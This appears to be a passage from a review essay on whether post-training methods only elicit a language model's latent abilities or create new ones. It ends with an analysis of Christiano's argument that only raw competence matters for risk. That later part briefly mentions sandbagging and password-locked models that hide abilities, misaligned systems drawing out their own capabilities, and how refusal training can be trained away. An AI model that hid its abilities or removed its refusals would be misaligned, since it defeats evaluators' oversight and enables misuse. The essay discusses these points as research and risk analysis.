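*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea of unlocking into a general claim, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for alignment training.

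"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also beat a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples. It could hold a conversation even though its fine-tuning data contained none, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this.

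These figures support a weaker claim than the hypothesis. People still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases, and the test measured which response they liked, so a model that wrote well could score well without being strong at anything difficult. LIMA also learned style more easily than it learned to refuse harmful requests, at least from the 13 examples of refusal in its training set. It responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

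Other researchers got a similar effect with no training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) cites Urial, a 2023 method by Lin and colleagues that aligns a base model through its prompt. Lin and colleagues also compared the tokens that base and tuned models choose. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result: the choices were nearly identical, and most of the differences involved stylistic tokens, such as words that link sentences. Still, a few tokens can change the rest of a response. A model that opens with "First, find the total" is likely to go on to work through the problem, and Kojima and colleagues got their results by adding five words to the prompt.

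*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* objects that such studies show only that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, not that ordinary alignment training is entirely superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and that its supporters appeal to three different facts: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, or that a prompt is enough. The paper offers a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Donoway and colleagues take a similar approach when they count the bits a model absorbs from its training data.

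*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trained models on debates among several models and tried to separate better reasoning from more superficial gains. Some of the improvement came simply from finishing answers. Before training, one small base model hit its token limit before finishing on about 75% of common-sense questions, and training fixed much of that. After subtracting this effect, the paper attributes 69–100% of the gains to better reasoning. But this category covers everything left after the subtraction, so it could include reasoning that the base model could already do, but did unreliably.

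The results in *Beyond Compression* (2026) are harder to explain in that way, because they cover many attempts at each problem. The paper studies distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, solved 10.5% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt and 68% within 224 attempts. After training, it solved 68.4% at the first attempt and 94% within 224. Elicitation alone could account for the gain at the first attempt, since the base model could already solve about as many problems within 224 attempts, but training also brought roughly another quarter of the problems within reach of 224 attempts.

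This fits Li and Liu's point that a model can gain a new ability by imitating demonstrations from a stronger model. The superficial alignment hypothesis and Lambert's elicitation interpretation are both most plausible for light post-training.

### Elicitation without human labels

When people supply the examples, some of the improvement might come from what the model learns from them. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, removed the human labels because of a safety concern. If models come to do things that people cannot reliably judge, they will learn human mistakes from training on human judgements, and developers will need another way to elicit the models' latent knowledge.

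Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts from a pile of unlabelled claims, for instance proposed solutions to mathematics problems that may be true or false. The base model itself has to label them. A good set of labels should be predictable, so that the model could guess each label from all the others, and it should contain no contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. The score for a set of labels is

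U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, P is the probability that the base model gives to that label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The second part is there because labelling everything "true" would be perfectly predictable.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so a search program builds one up:

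1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example and has the model label it in the light of the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions this causes, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it occasionally keeps the change anyway, so that the search does not get stuck, and it does this less often as time goes on.

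Researchers can then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels. Llama models trained this way judged mathematics solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% when trained on the correct labels. On a test about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. The team also chose a task that models do much better than people, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators got about 60% right, and the model got about 80% right whether it was trained on its own labels or the correct ones.

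With ordinary prompting, the same base models had often done no better than chance on the first three tasks. The models were given no answers, so the knowledge behind the improvement must have come from pretraining. The pretraining data may have included the correct labels, which the researchers could not check for Llama. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which combinations of behaviour are likely, and argues that favouring coherent combinations guards against overfitting. The paper notes that although this step uses no labels, the training pipeline as a whole is partly supervised.

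The method fails when there is nothing to elicit. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing because it had no information about this preference and its judgments of poem quality did not depend on mentions of the sun.

They also used the method on a commercial model. They had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison does not show directly which one users would prefer. Still, a technique meant for supervising models that people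 cannot judge also produced a useful assistant with much less human labour. This is among the purest cases of elicitation in the literature, but it could still have a capabilities externality if cheaper training counts as one.

### How much pretraining the same improvement would cost

Techniques that improve different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues compare them by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the technique does. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

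One estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting comes from comparing two sizes of PaLM that Google trained on the same amount of text. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% with a chain of thought, and the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without one. Training the larger model took about nine times as much compute, so on that test the technique helped at least as much as that increase in compute.

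Davidson and colleagues estimated such figures from other researchers' published results. The table lists their estimates for several techniques, the extra training each one needs, and how each affects the cost of running the model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 times |
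| Chain of thought | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
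| Fine-tuning on the model's own tested code | over 22 in programming | 0.04% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT's training | over 3,900 on following instructions, over 130 on some benchmarks, none on many | 0.31% | unchanged |

The estimates are rough. For InstructGPT, even the training share is well below what OpenAI's compute figures imply. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best. Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which makes the smaller one with a chain of thought look better than it should, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains in data from newer models. The gain also depends on scale. At 8 billion parameters, a chain of thought slightly lowered PaLM's score on GSM8K. All the figures describe models from 2023 or earlier and cannot simply be applied to current ones, which already have many of these techniques built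 into their training.

The figure of 3,900 needs particular care. It is the product of a factor of 30 for the demonstrations and 130 for RLHF, but Davidson and colleagues themselves doubt that gains from separate techniques multiply. It is also based on human preference, which the training aimed to increase. Most importantly, a high figure can mean that pretraining is an inefficient way to get the improvement. GPT-3 became only slightly better at following instructions as it grew, so almost any direct method of improving this would have seemed equivalent to an enormous amount of pretraining.

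The factor of nine for chain of thought is harder to reconcile with calling these techniques "only elicitation". When pretraining improves mathematics, people count that as an advance in capabilities. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, a ninefold increase takes about 19 months. It would be odd to say that a company advanced capabilities by training a larger model over those months, but that another company did not when it got the same scores from eight worked examples.

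The two companies do differ, though, when both use the worked examples. With a chain of thought, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 56.9%. The prompt brought the smaller model closer to its limit, while the extra pretraining raised the limit. Pretraining also tends to improve a model at many tasks, whereas many of the techniques in the table help with only a few. So "elicitation" can still be the right word for what the prompt did. Calling it "only" elicitation is harder to defend, because that suggests a small effect, and on multi-step arithmetic the prompt helped as much as a ninefold increase in compute.

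## When reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers can be checked, grew out of RLHF. The main difference is that the scores come from a program instead of a reward model. The program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs code on a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

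A program like this is harder to fool than a reward model, so developers have less need for the penalty that keeps an RLHF-trained model close to its starting point, and many drop it. Checking also takes few resources and needs no human labels, so training can go on for much longer. The penalty and the short training run were two of the main reasons to think that RLHF mostly brings out existing abilities. Without them, reinforcement learning might go from eliciting abilities to creating them. It has done so outside language, where programs started with no skill at Go and Atari games and learned by trial and error to play better than people.

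There is also a reason for doubt, which is that the algorithm can reinforce only what the model already produces. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model answers each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore gets no signal from the problems just beyond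 its reach, where it most needs to learn something new.

### Base models that catch up

If training has taught a model to solve new problems, it should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts both get. If training has only made the model more consistent, its lead should shrink as attempts increase. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a range of trained models, comparing their pass@k with that of their base models for k up to 1,024.

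The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Further experiments on programming and problems with images started from models that had already had some post-training. The starting models and the reinforcement-trained versions got the same prompts, without worked examples.

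The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the results for programming and images followed the same pattern. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 when given enough attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

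Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at intervals on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to be right at the first attempt, while the share of problems it could solve at all fell by about 5 points. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how both can happen. Suppose a base model gets one problem right 30% of the time and another 3% of the time. Its average success rate is 16.5% at the first attempt, and it will almost certainly solve both problems within 256 attempts. If training raises its chance on the first problem to 95% but lowers its chance on the second to 0.01%,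 its average success rate rises to about 48% at the first attempt but falls to about 51% within 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning both relies on the base model and is limited by it. A language model can write so many different texts that random exploration would almost never earn a reward, so training depends on the base model to propose sensible answers. But answers very unlike the ones the base model tends to give are usually nonsense, and training discourages them. The researchers got a different result when they tested a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every value of k, as one would expect if it had learned something new from DeepSeek-R1.

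In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a base model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it was right 23.5% of the time at the first attempt, and it solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. This is strong evidence of elicitation for these problems, but they were not very hard for the base model to begin with.

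In a related test, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly all of the gain from training, since the trained model scored 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, the examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from training, since the trained model scored 61.4%.

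Much of the early gain in Du and colleagues' experiments was in formatting. Their program rewarded a right answer only if the model put it in a required format. In a short run, the share of answers that were both right and correctly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were right in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The team reproduced around 80% of the gain without training the base model, by strengthening a few patterns in its internal activity that mostly related to formatting.

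After 2,000 more training steps, however, the share of right answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The team calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Because the gain is in first-attempt accuracy, it could come from new solutions or from reaching old ones more reliably.

### Problems the base model did not solve

Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Other researchers have expanded this range by changing what the model is given during training.

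Cai and colleagues started with problems that give reinforcement learning no signal, sampling a model 256 times on each training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, trained it with ordinary GRPO, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions were new information, so the gain didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. But 20 solutions per round is very little teaching, and reinforcement learning seems to have greatly increased its effect.

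Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to increase the share of problems Mathstral-7B could solve given many attempts, without showing it any correct solutions. Each training prompt contained a problem, a smaller model's wrong attempt at a different problem, and a warning that the attempt might contain errors. Mathstral-7B had to write its own solution. On the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, which are too recent to have been in either model's training data, pass@1024 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and from 62.7% to 71.7%, respectively. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 66.9% and 61.6%.

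The model went from no correct answers in at least 2,048 samples to some on 13 of the 60 problems, and from some to none on two. The irrelevant drafts may have helped by making the model's attempts longer and more varied, which gave it more kinds of solution for training to reinforce. Its first attempt was still correct only about 6% of the time, so most of the correct answers it gained were still rare.

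The remaining case is an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. Yue and colleagues had suggested that training agents with reinforcement learning might get past the base model's limits, because an agent receives new information from its environment as it works. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that Databricks trained from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. The agent searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. On a set of biomedical questions, a grader scored each answer by how many of the expected facts it contained. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher on average than the base model's best score in sixteen. The trained agent scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts tested, and the improvement grew with each round.

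Databricks also tracked results on individual questions for a version of the agent that has to identify a person or thing from several clues. The developers excluded from training every question that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, the agent answered 37.2% of the excluded questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

Sixteen attempts is a small number, however. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and it would then have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 more. Some of the 37.2% would probably have gone from failure to success without any training, and the base model might have caught up at 256 attempts. This objection is weaker for the biomedical questions, which were not selected for earlier failures, but those results also don't show what would happen with many more attempts.

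### Combining skills

Training can make whole solutions reachable by improving the individual steps. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising the success rate on each step to 70%, a little more than double, raises the probability of solving the whole problem to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which is about 70 times as high as before.

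Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of calculation that the models could not have memorised. In one, the model combines two three-letter codes by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, starting from A = 0 and going back to A after Z, so that ACZ and BBC give BDB. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems with a single operation and tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least one in eight after training, and the average success rate on those problems was about 60%. But the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

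Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because they treat a problem that a model fails 128 times as one it cannot solve. Their classification depends heavily on that threshold. A model with a success rate of 0.24% fails 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but it has a 95% chance of at least one success in about 1,230 attempts. Sampling ten times as much may have been enough to find some of the "new" abilities.

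In these tasks, the problem shows which operations to perform. Combining skills may be harder when the model has to work out which ones to combine. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought models above 69% accuracy on each skill, but that the same models usually failed on problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

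Yuan and colleagues got a more positive result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), where reinforcement learning seems to have created a new ability from existing ones. They first trained models on individual functions, such as f and g, but never on applying one to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute f(g(x)), and the models could use what they had learned about combining functions in new settings.

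But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment with a different outcome. Models first learned to solve small algebra problems and were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. Reinforcement learning extended their skill to these longer chains only when the first stage had included some chains of two. Without those, it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

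### Qu's two measurements

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these results conflict only if one expects reinforcement learning to affect every model the same way. Its effect depends on what the base model already has, and Qu proposes measuring two things before training.

*Full-solution support* is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution. Qu measures it by pass@k at the largest feasible k, which roughly tests whether the solution lies within the model's accessible support.

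*Primitive coverage* is how well the model performs each step when told which step to take and given the intermediate results. Qu sets it equal to the success rate on the hardest step, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

These measurements give three regimes:

- **Amplification.** Support and coverage are both high. The model already produces whole solutions, and reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. Scores should rise mainly at small k, as Yue and colleagues found.
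- **Composition-limited.** Coverage is high but support is low, so the model can take every step but rarely puts them together. Reinforcement learning can teach the combination if the model occasionally stumbles on it. Yuan and colleagues' models belong here.
- **Acquisition-limited.** Both are low, because at least one necessary skill is missing or unreliable. The model probably needs new examples before reinforcement learning can help.

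A model might also produce whole solutions while failing tests of the separate steps. Qu takes this as a sign that the measurement is wrong or that the model is using a shortcut or a memorised answer.

To test the idea, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 52817 gives 28175, and applying G to that gives 58175. Each test problem needed two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of examples, then gave them all the same 150 updates of GRPO, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the share of 150 new problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

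| Examples in the earlier fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

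After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single combined problem in the test. Reinforcement learning from this starting point did not help the two Qwen models. With 100 examples of combinations, Qwen3 solved 6% of problems at the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. With 300 examples, it already solved 75% at the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99%. In the 300-example case, there was little left to gain at 64 attempts, which is the pattern Qu predicts for amplification.

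Gemma appears to be an exception, since it went from 0% to 50% after learning only the separate operations. But Qu checked the problems used in the reinforcement learning and found that, before the training began, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. That rate, perhaps one correct answer in 20,000, was enough for reinforcement learning to bring Gemma to 48% on the new problems at the first attempt.

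The experiment supports the first measurement more than the second. Models that had seen G only inside 300 combined examples scored close to zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu concedes that no one has yet shown that primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support does not. The tasks were also artificial, and real mathematics divides less neatly into steps. Still, much of the dispute is explained by the central finding that reinforcement learning helped only when the model could already find some complete solutions, and that a small amount of other training could enable it to find them.

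### What pass@k leaves open

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries, which is close to what Deng's models scored at pass@1024 before training. Language models do not guess evenly across the range, so their scores are not necessarily due to luck.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that their models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, excluding those that were easy to guess, the base model had done so for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck does not explain most of the base models' success. The base models also caught up with the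 trained models on programming problems, which give clearer evidence because a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

The base model's measured limit also depends on the prompt format. Deng tested the untrained Mathstral-7B with two formats. On AIME 2025, its pass@1024 was 58.4% with the first format and 64.2% with the second. On AIME 2026, it was 62.7% with the first and 55.5% with the second. Changing the format therefore moved the supposed limit by 6 or 7 points, about half of Deng's largest gain from training. Deng's trained model still scored higher than the base model with either format.

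Cases where the base model barely has the ability are harder to classify. Qu would count reinforcing a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts as amplification, just like reinforcing one that appears once in five, as long as the training run can find it. If training then makes the solution nearly certain, the only benefit to someone who needs a single answer and can check it is that they need fewer samples.

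The case is different when the solution is one part of a larger task. Suppose a project needs five such parts in succession, and nobody can tell whether they are right until the end. The base model would complete it once in 10²⁵ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate on each part to 99%, the model completes the project 95% of the time. If someone could check each part before the next one began, the base model could also finish, after about 500,000 attempts at individual parts. So when nobody can check the parts along the way, training that only elicits them can create the ability to complete the whole project. Long projects often lack such checks, so "only elicitation" is a poor description of such a large gain in reliability.

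### How more training moves the line

These experiments support Li and Liu's point that a method's name does not settle whether it elicits latent capabilities or creates new ones. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, while Deng found that it widened the range.

The amount of training matters too. In the run that Yue and colleagues tested at intervals, the model answered 128 problems eight times each at every step. Over 450 steps, it produced about 460,000 answers, or 230 for each of the 2,000 training problems. A run of that size would rarely find a solution that the base model could not produce in 256 attempts, so it is unsurprising that pass@256 did not rise. A developer who samples 100 times as much can find, and then reinforce, solutions about 100 times as rare. When Yue and colleagues increased the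 number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, though the base model still scored higher. They left open whether a much larger run would overtake it. Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and at most a few thousand steps, so they are weak evidence about the largest runs at leading companies.

Repeated rounds of training can extend a model's abilities further. Once a model becomes reliable at single steps, it begins to produce short solutions, which the next round can reinforce. Reliable short solutions then make longer ones possible. An evaluator who compared each version only with the previous one might conclude that training had only elicited existing abilities, even if the final model could solve problems that the original would not have solved in any realistic number of attempts.

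## The argument that only raw competence matters for risk

On the raw-competence view, a technique that only elicits abilities a model already has adds little or nothing to the danger from AI, even if it greatly improves the product.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team there, took a position close to this in 2023. He was answering critics who said that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making language models more useful and profitable. He replied that RLHF did not seem to increase the capabilities "directly relevant to risk", and that it had only an indirect effect, through usefulness. Christiano did not write out a formal argument, but a reconstruction needs three premises:

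1. Catastrophic risk depends on what a system could do, because a misaligned system or a determined misuser would bring out its abilities without a safety researcher's help.
2. Elicitation does not raise what a system could do.
3. Elicitation makes systems more useful, but any effect of this on risk is indirect and small.

It follows that elicitation research is not a capabilities advance in the sense that matters for risk.

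The claim that elicitation does not increase what a system could do comes from Christiano's remark about RLHF, though he did not extend it to every kind of elicitation. He also thought that any effect from making systems more useful was small. He did not explain why some capabilities bear directly on risk and others do not. One possible explanation, reconstructed here, is that misaligned systems and misusers would draw out latent capabilities without help.

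Premises 1 and 2 are about the model that the technique improves, while premise 3 is about later models, which may arrive sooner because the improved one is useful. Someone could accept that instruction tuning left GPT-3 no more dangerous and still think that it sped up the arrival of a dangerous successor.

### What a system could do and what people can get it to do

Suppose two models can attack computer networks. The stronger one could shut down a well-defended power grid, but nobody knows the prompt that would bring this ability out, and with ordinary prompts it succeeds about once in a million attempts. The weaker one can break only into small businesses' networks, but it succeeds 19 times out of 20 when simply asked. A criminal who had both would use the weaker one, and in the first month it would probably do all the damage, even though the stronger model would be the more dangerous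 one if risk depended only on what a system could do.

A defender of the argument can reply that even a large number of break-ins at small businesses is not a catastrophe. The stronger model can black out a country as soon as one person finds the right prompt, which anyone can then copy, while the weaker model cannot do so however reliable it is. When Wei and colleagues looked for a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list, two of them failed and a third succeeded, so it would be rash to assume that nobody will find the prompt for a blackout.

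This is a good reply, but it changes the premise. Risk now depends on two things:

expected harm ≈ chance that someone brings out the ability × harm if they do.

Raw competence limits how much harm a model can do, but elicitation research can still affect how likely that harm is. A technique that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 50% multiplies the expected harm by fifty, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% makes little difference. The premise holds only where the chance would be nearly the same without the safety researcher's work, and whether it would be differs for misalignment, misuse and accidents.

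A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it is competent enough, it needs nobody else to bring out its abilities, so raw competence is the right thing to worry about. Elicitation research even reduces the danger by showing evaluators what the system can do. An evaluator who looked only at ordinary use would have underestimated the sandbagging models Taylor and colleagues trained.

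But a base model is a poor candidate for such a system. It continues text and does not pursue any one goal for long, so it can have a dangerous ability without any tendency to use it. Post-training that gets a model to keep working at a task for hours, check its results and recover from mistakes would also help it pursue an unintended goal. A system also cannot always elicit its own abilities. If it tried to improve itself by reinforcement learning, it might produce too few correct solutions to learn from, as Greenblatt and colleagues' locked model did in mathematics. A defender of the argument can answer that companies will train their models to be persistent anyway, because persistent agents are worth money. That seems right, but it is a claim about companies' behavior rather than the system's competence.

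How much published elicitation methods increase the risk of misuse depends largely on the misuser. They may add little for a well-funded group that has a copy of the model's parameters, because it can train the model further, and in the password-locked experiments one good demonstration often recovered most of a hidden ability. But the demonstrations had to be good, and a group that wants a model to design something none of its members understand has no good demonstrations to train it on.

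Usability matters more for people with less skill. Say that ten groups could get a dangerous ability out of a base model, and that 10,000 people would use it if a plain request were enough. A technique that makes plain requests work would multiply the number of possible misusers by a thousand without changing raw competence. OpenAI saw a mild version of this when it found that InstructGPT followed harmful instructions better than GPT-3. In the argument's favour, most of the 10,000 would lack the money, equipment or patience to cause a catastrophe, and the developer can use RLHF to train the model to refuse their requests. Refusal training works best when the developer keeps the parameters private, since anyone who has them can try to train the refusals away.

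Accidents fit the premise worst. The harm comes from a failure in ordinary use, not from someone bringing out a hidden ability, so it depends on how often people use the model and what they trust it with. A model that fails in 10% of uses will fail 100 times in 1,000 uses. If better training cuts the failure rate to 1% and people then use the model a million times, it will fail 10,000 times. The defender can point out that each use has become safer and that most failures are minor. But people will put a model in charge of a power grid only once it is reliable enough, and only then can one of its failures black out the grid.

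### Whether elicitation leaves raw competence unchanged

Premise 2 is close to true by definition. Raw competence already includes everything latent in the model, so a technique that raised it would not be pure elicitation. The claim that a particular technique only elicits latent capabilities does need evidence, and for InstructGPT the evidence is good. OpenAI used little extra compute, penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and saw scores on several standard benchmarks fall slightly.

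The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because its effect changes with scale. A method that only elicits existing abilities in a small experiment may create new ones in a run a thousand times as large, and the researcher who publishes it does not control how large other people's runs are.

Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggest how much post-training can improve models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A defender of the argument can reply that elicitation alone might raise the score, because the index measures what models do rather than what they could do. The comparison is also loose because companies have put much of their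 effort into reasoning models.

If risk depended on raw competence alone, developers would want to measure that competence directly. The closest measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

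If those skills are latent in the base model, a limit on loss would still track raw competence. If reinforcement learning creates some of them, two models with the same loss could differ in raw competence, and a company could comply with the limit while its models became more dangerous. Kaplan warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

### Christiano's case that the indirect effect is small

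An indirect effect can still be large, but Christiano gave separate reasons for thinking this one was small. He thought RLHF made little difference to AI companies' income at the time, because training on good demonstrations worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more later, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and do not aim to speed it up, so the capabilities progress they cause by accident should be a small part of the total. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. One critic, however, estimated that ChatGPT alone led to around $10 billion of investment.

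Christiano also thought that keeping AI unhelpful was a bad way to gain time. He compared it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. This might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, but someone who wants taxes to do less harm would be making every existing tax worse in the hope of preventing a few future ones. Similarly, people who hold back a method for getting AI systems to do what users want make today's systems worse, and gain only whatever delay comes from disappointment with those systems.

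The analogy is persuasive if the delay is short but weakens if it is long, because extra time is worth more in AI safety than in tax policy. If a method for controlling powerful systems would be ready only two years before they arrive, delaying them another year would increase that margin by half. Someone who expected to gain that year could reasonably put up with a lot of unhelpful software. The analogy therefore depends on the premise that the effect through usefulness is small, so it cannot support that premise. Another of Christiano's reasons to doubt the value of delay was that unused abilities may pile up and then come into use suddenly.

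### AI systems that do AI research

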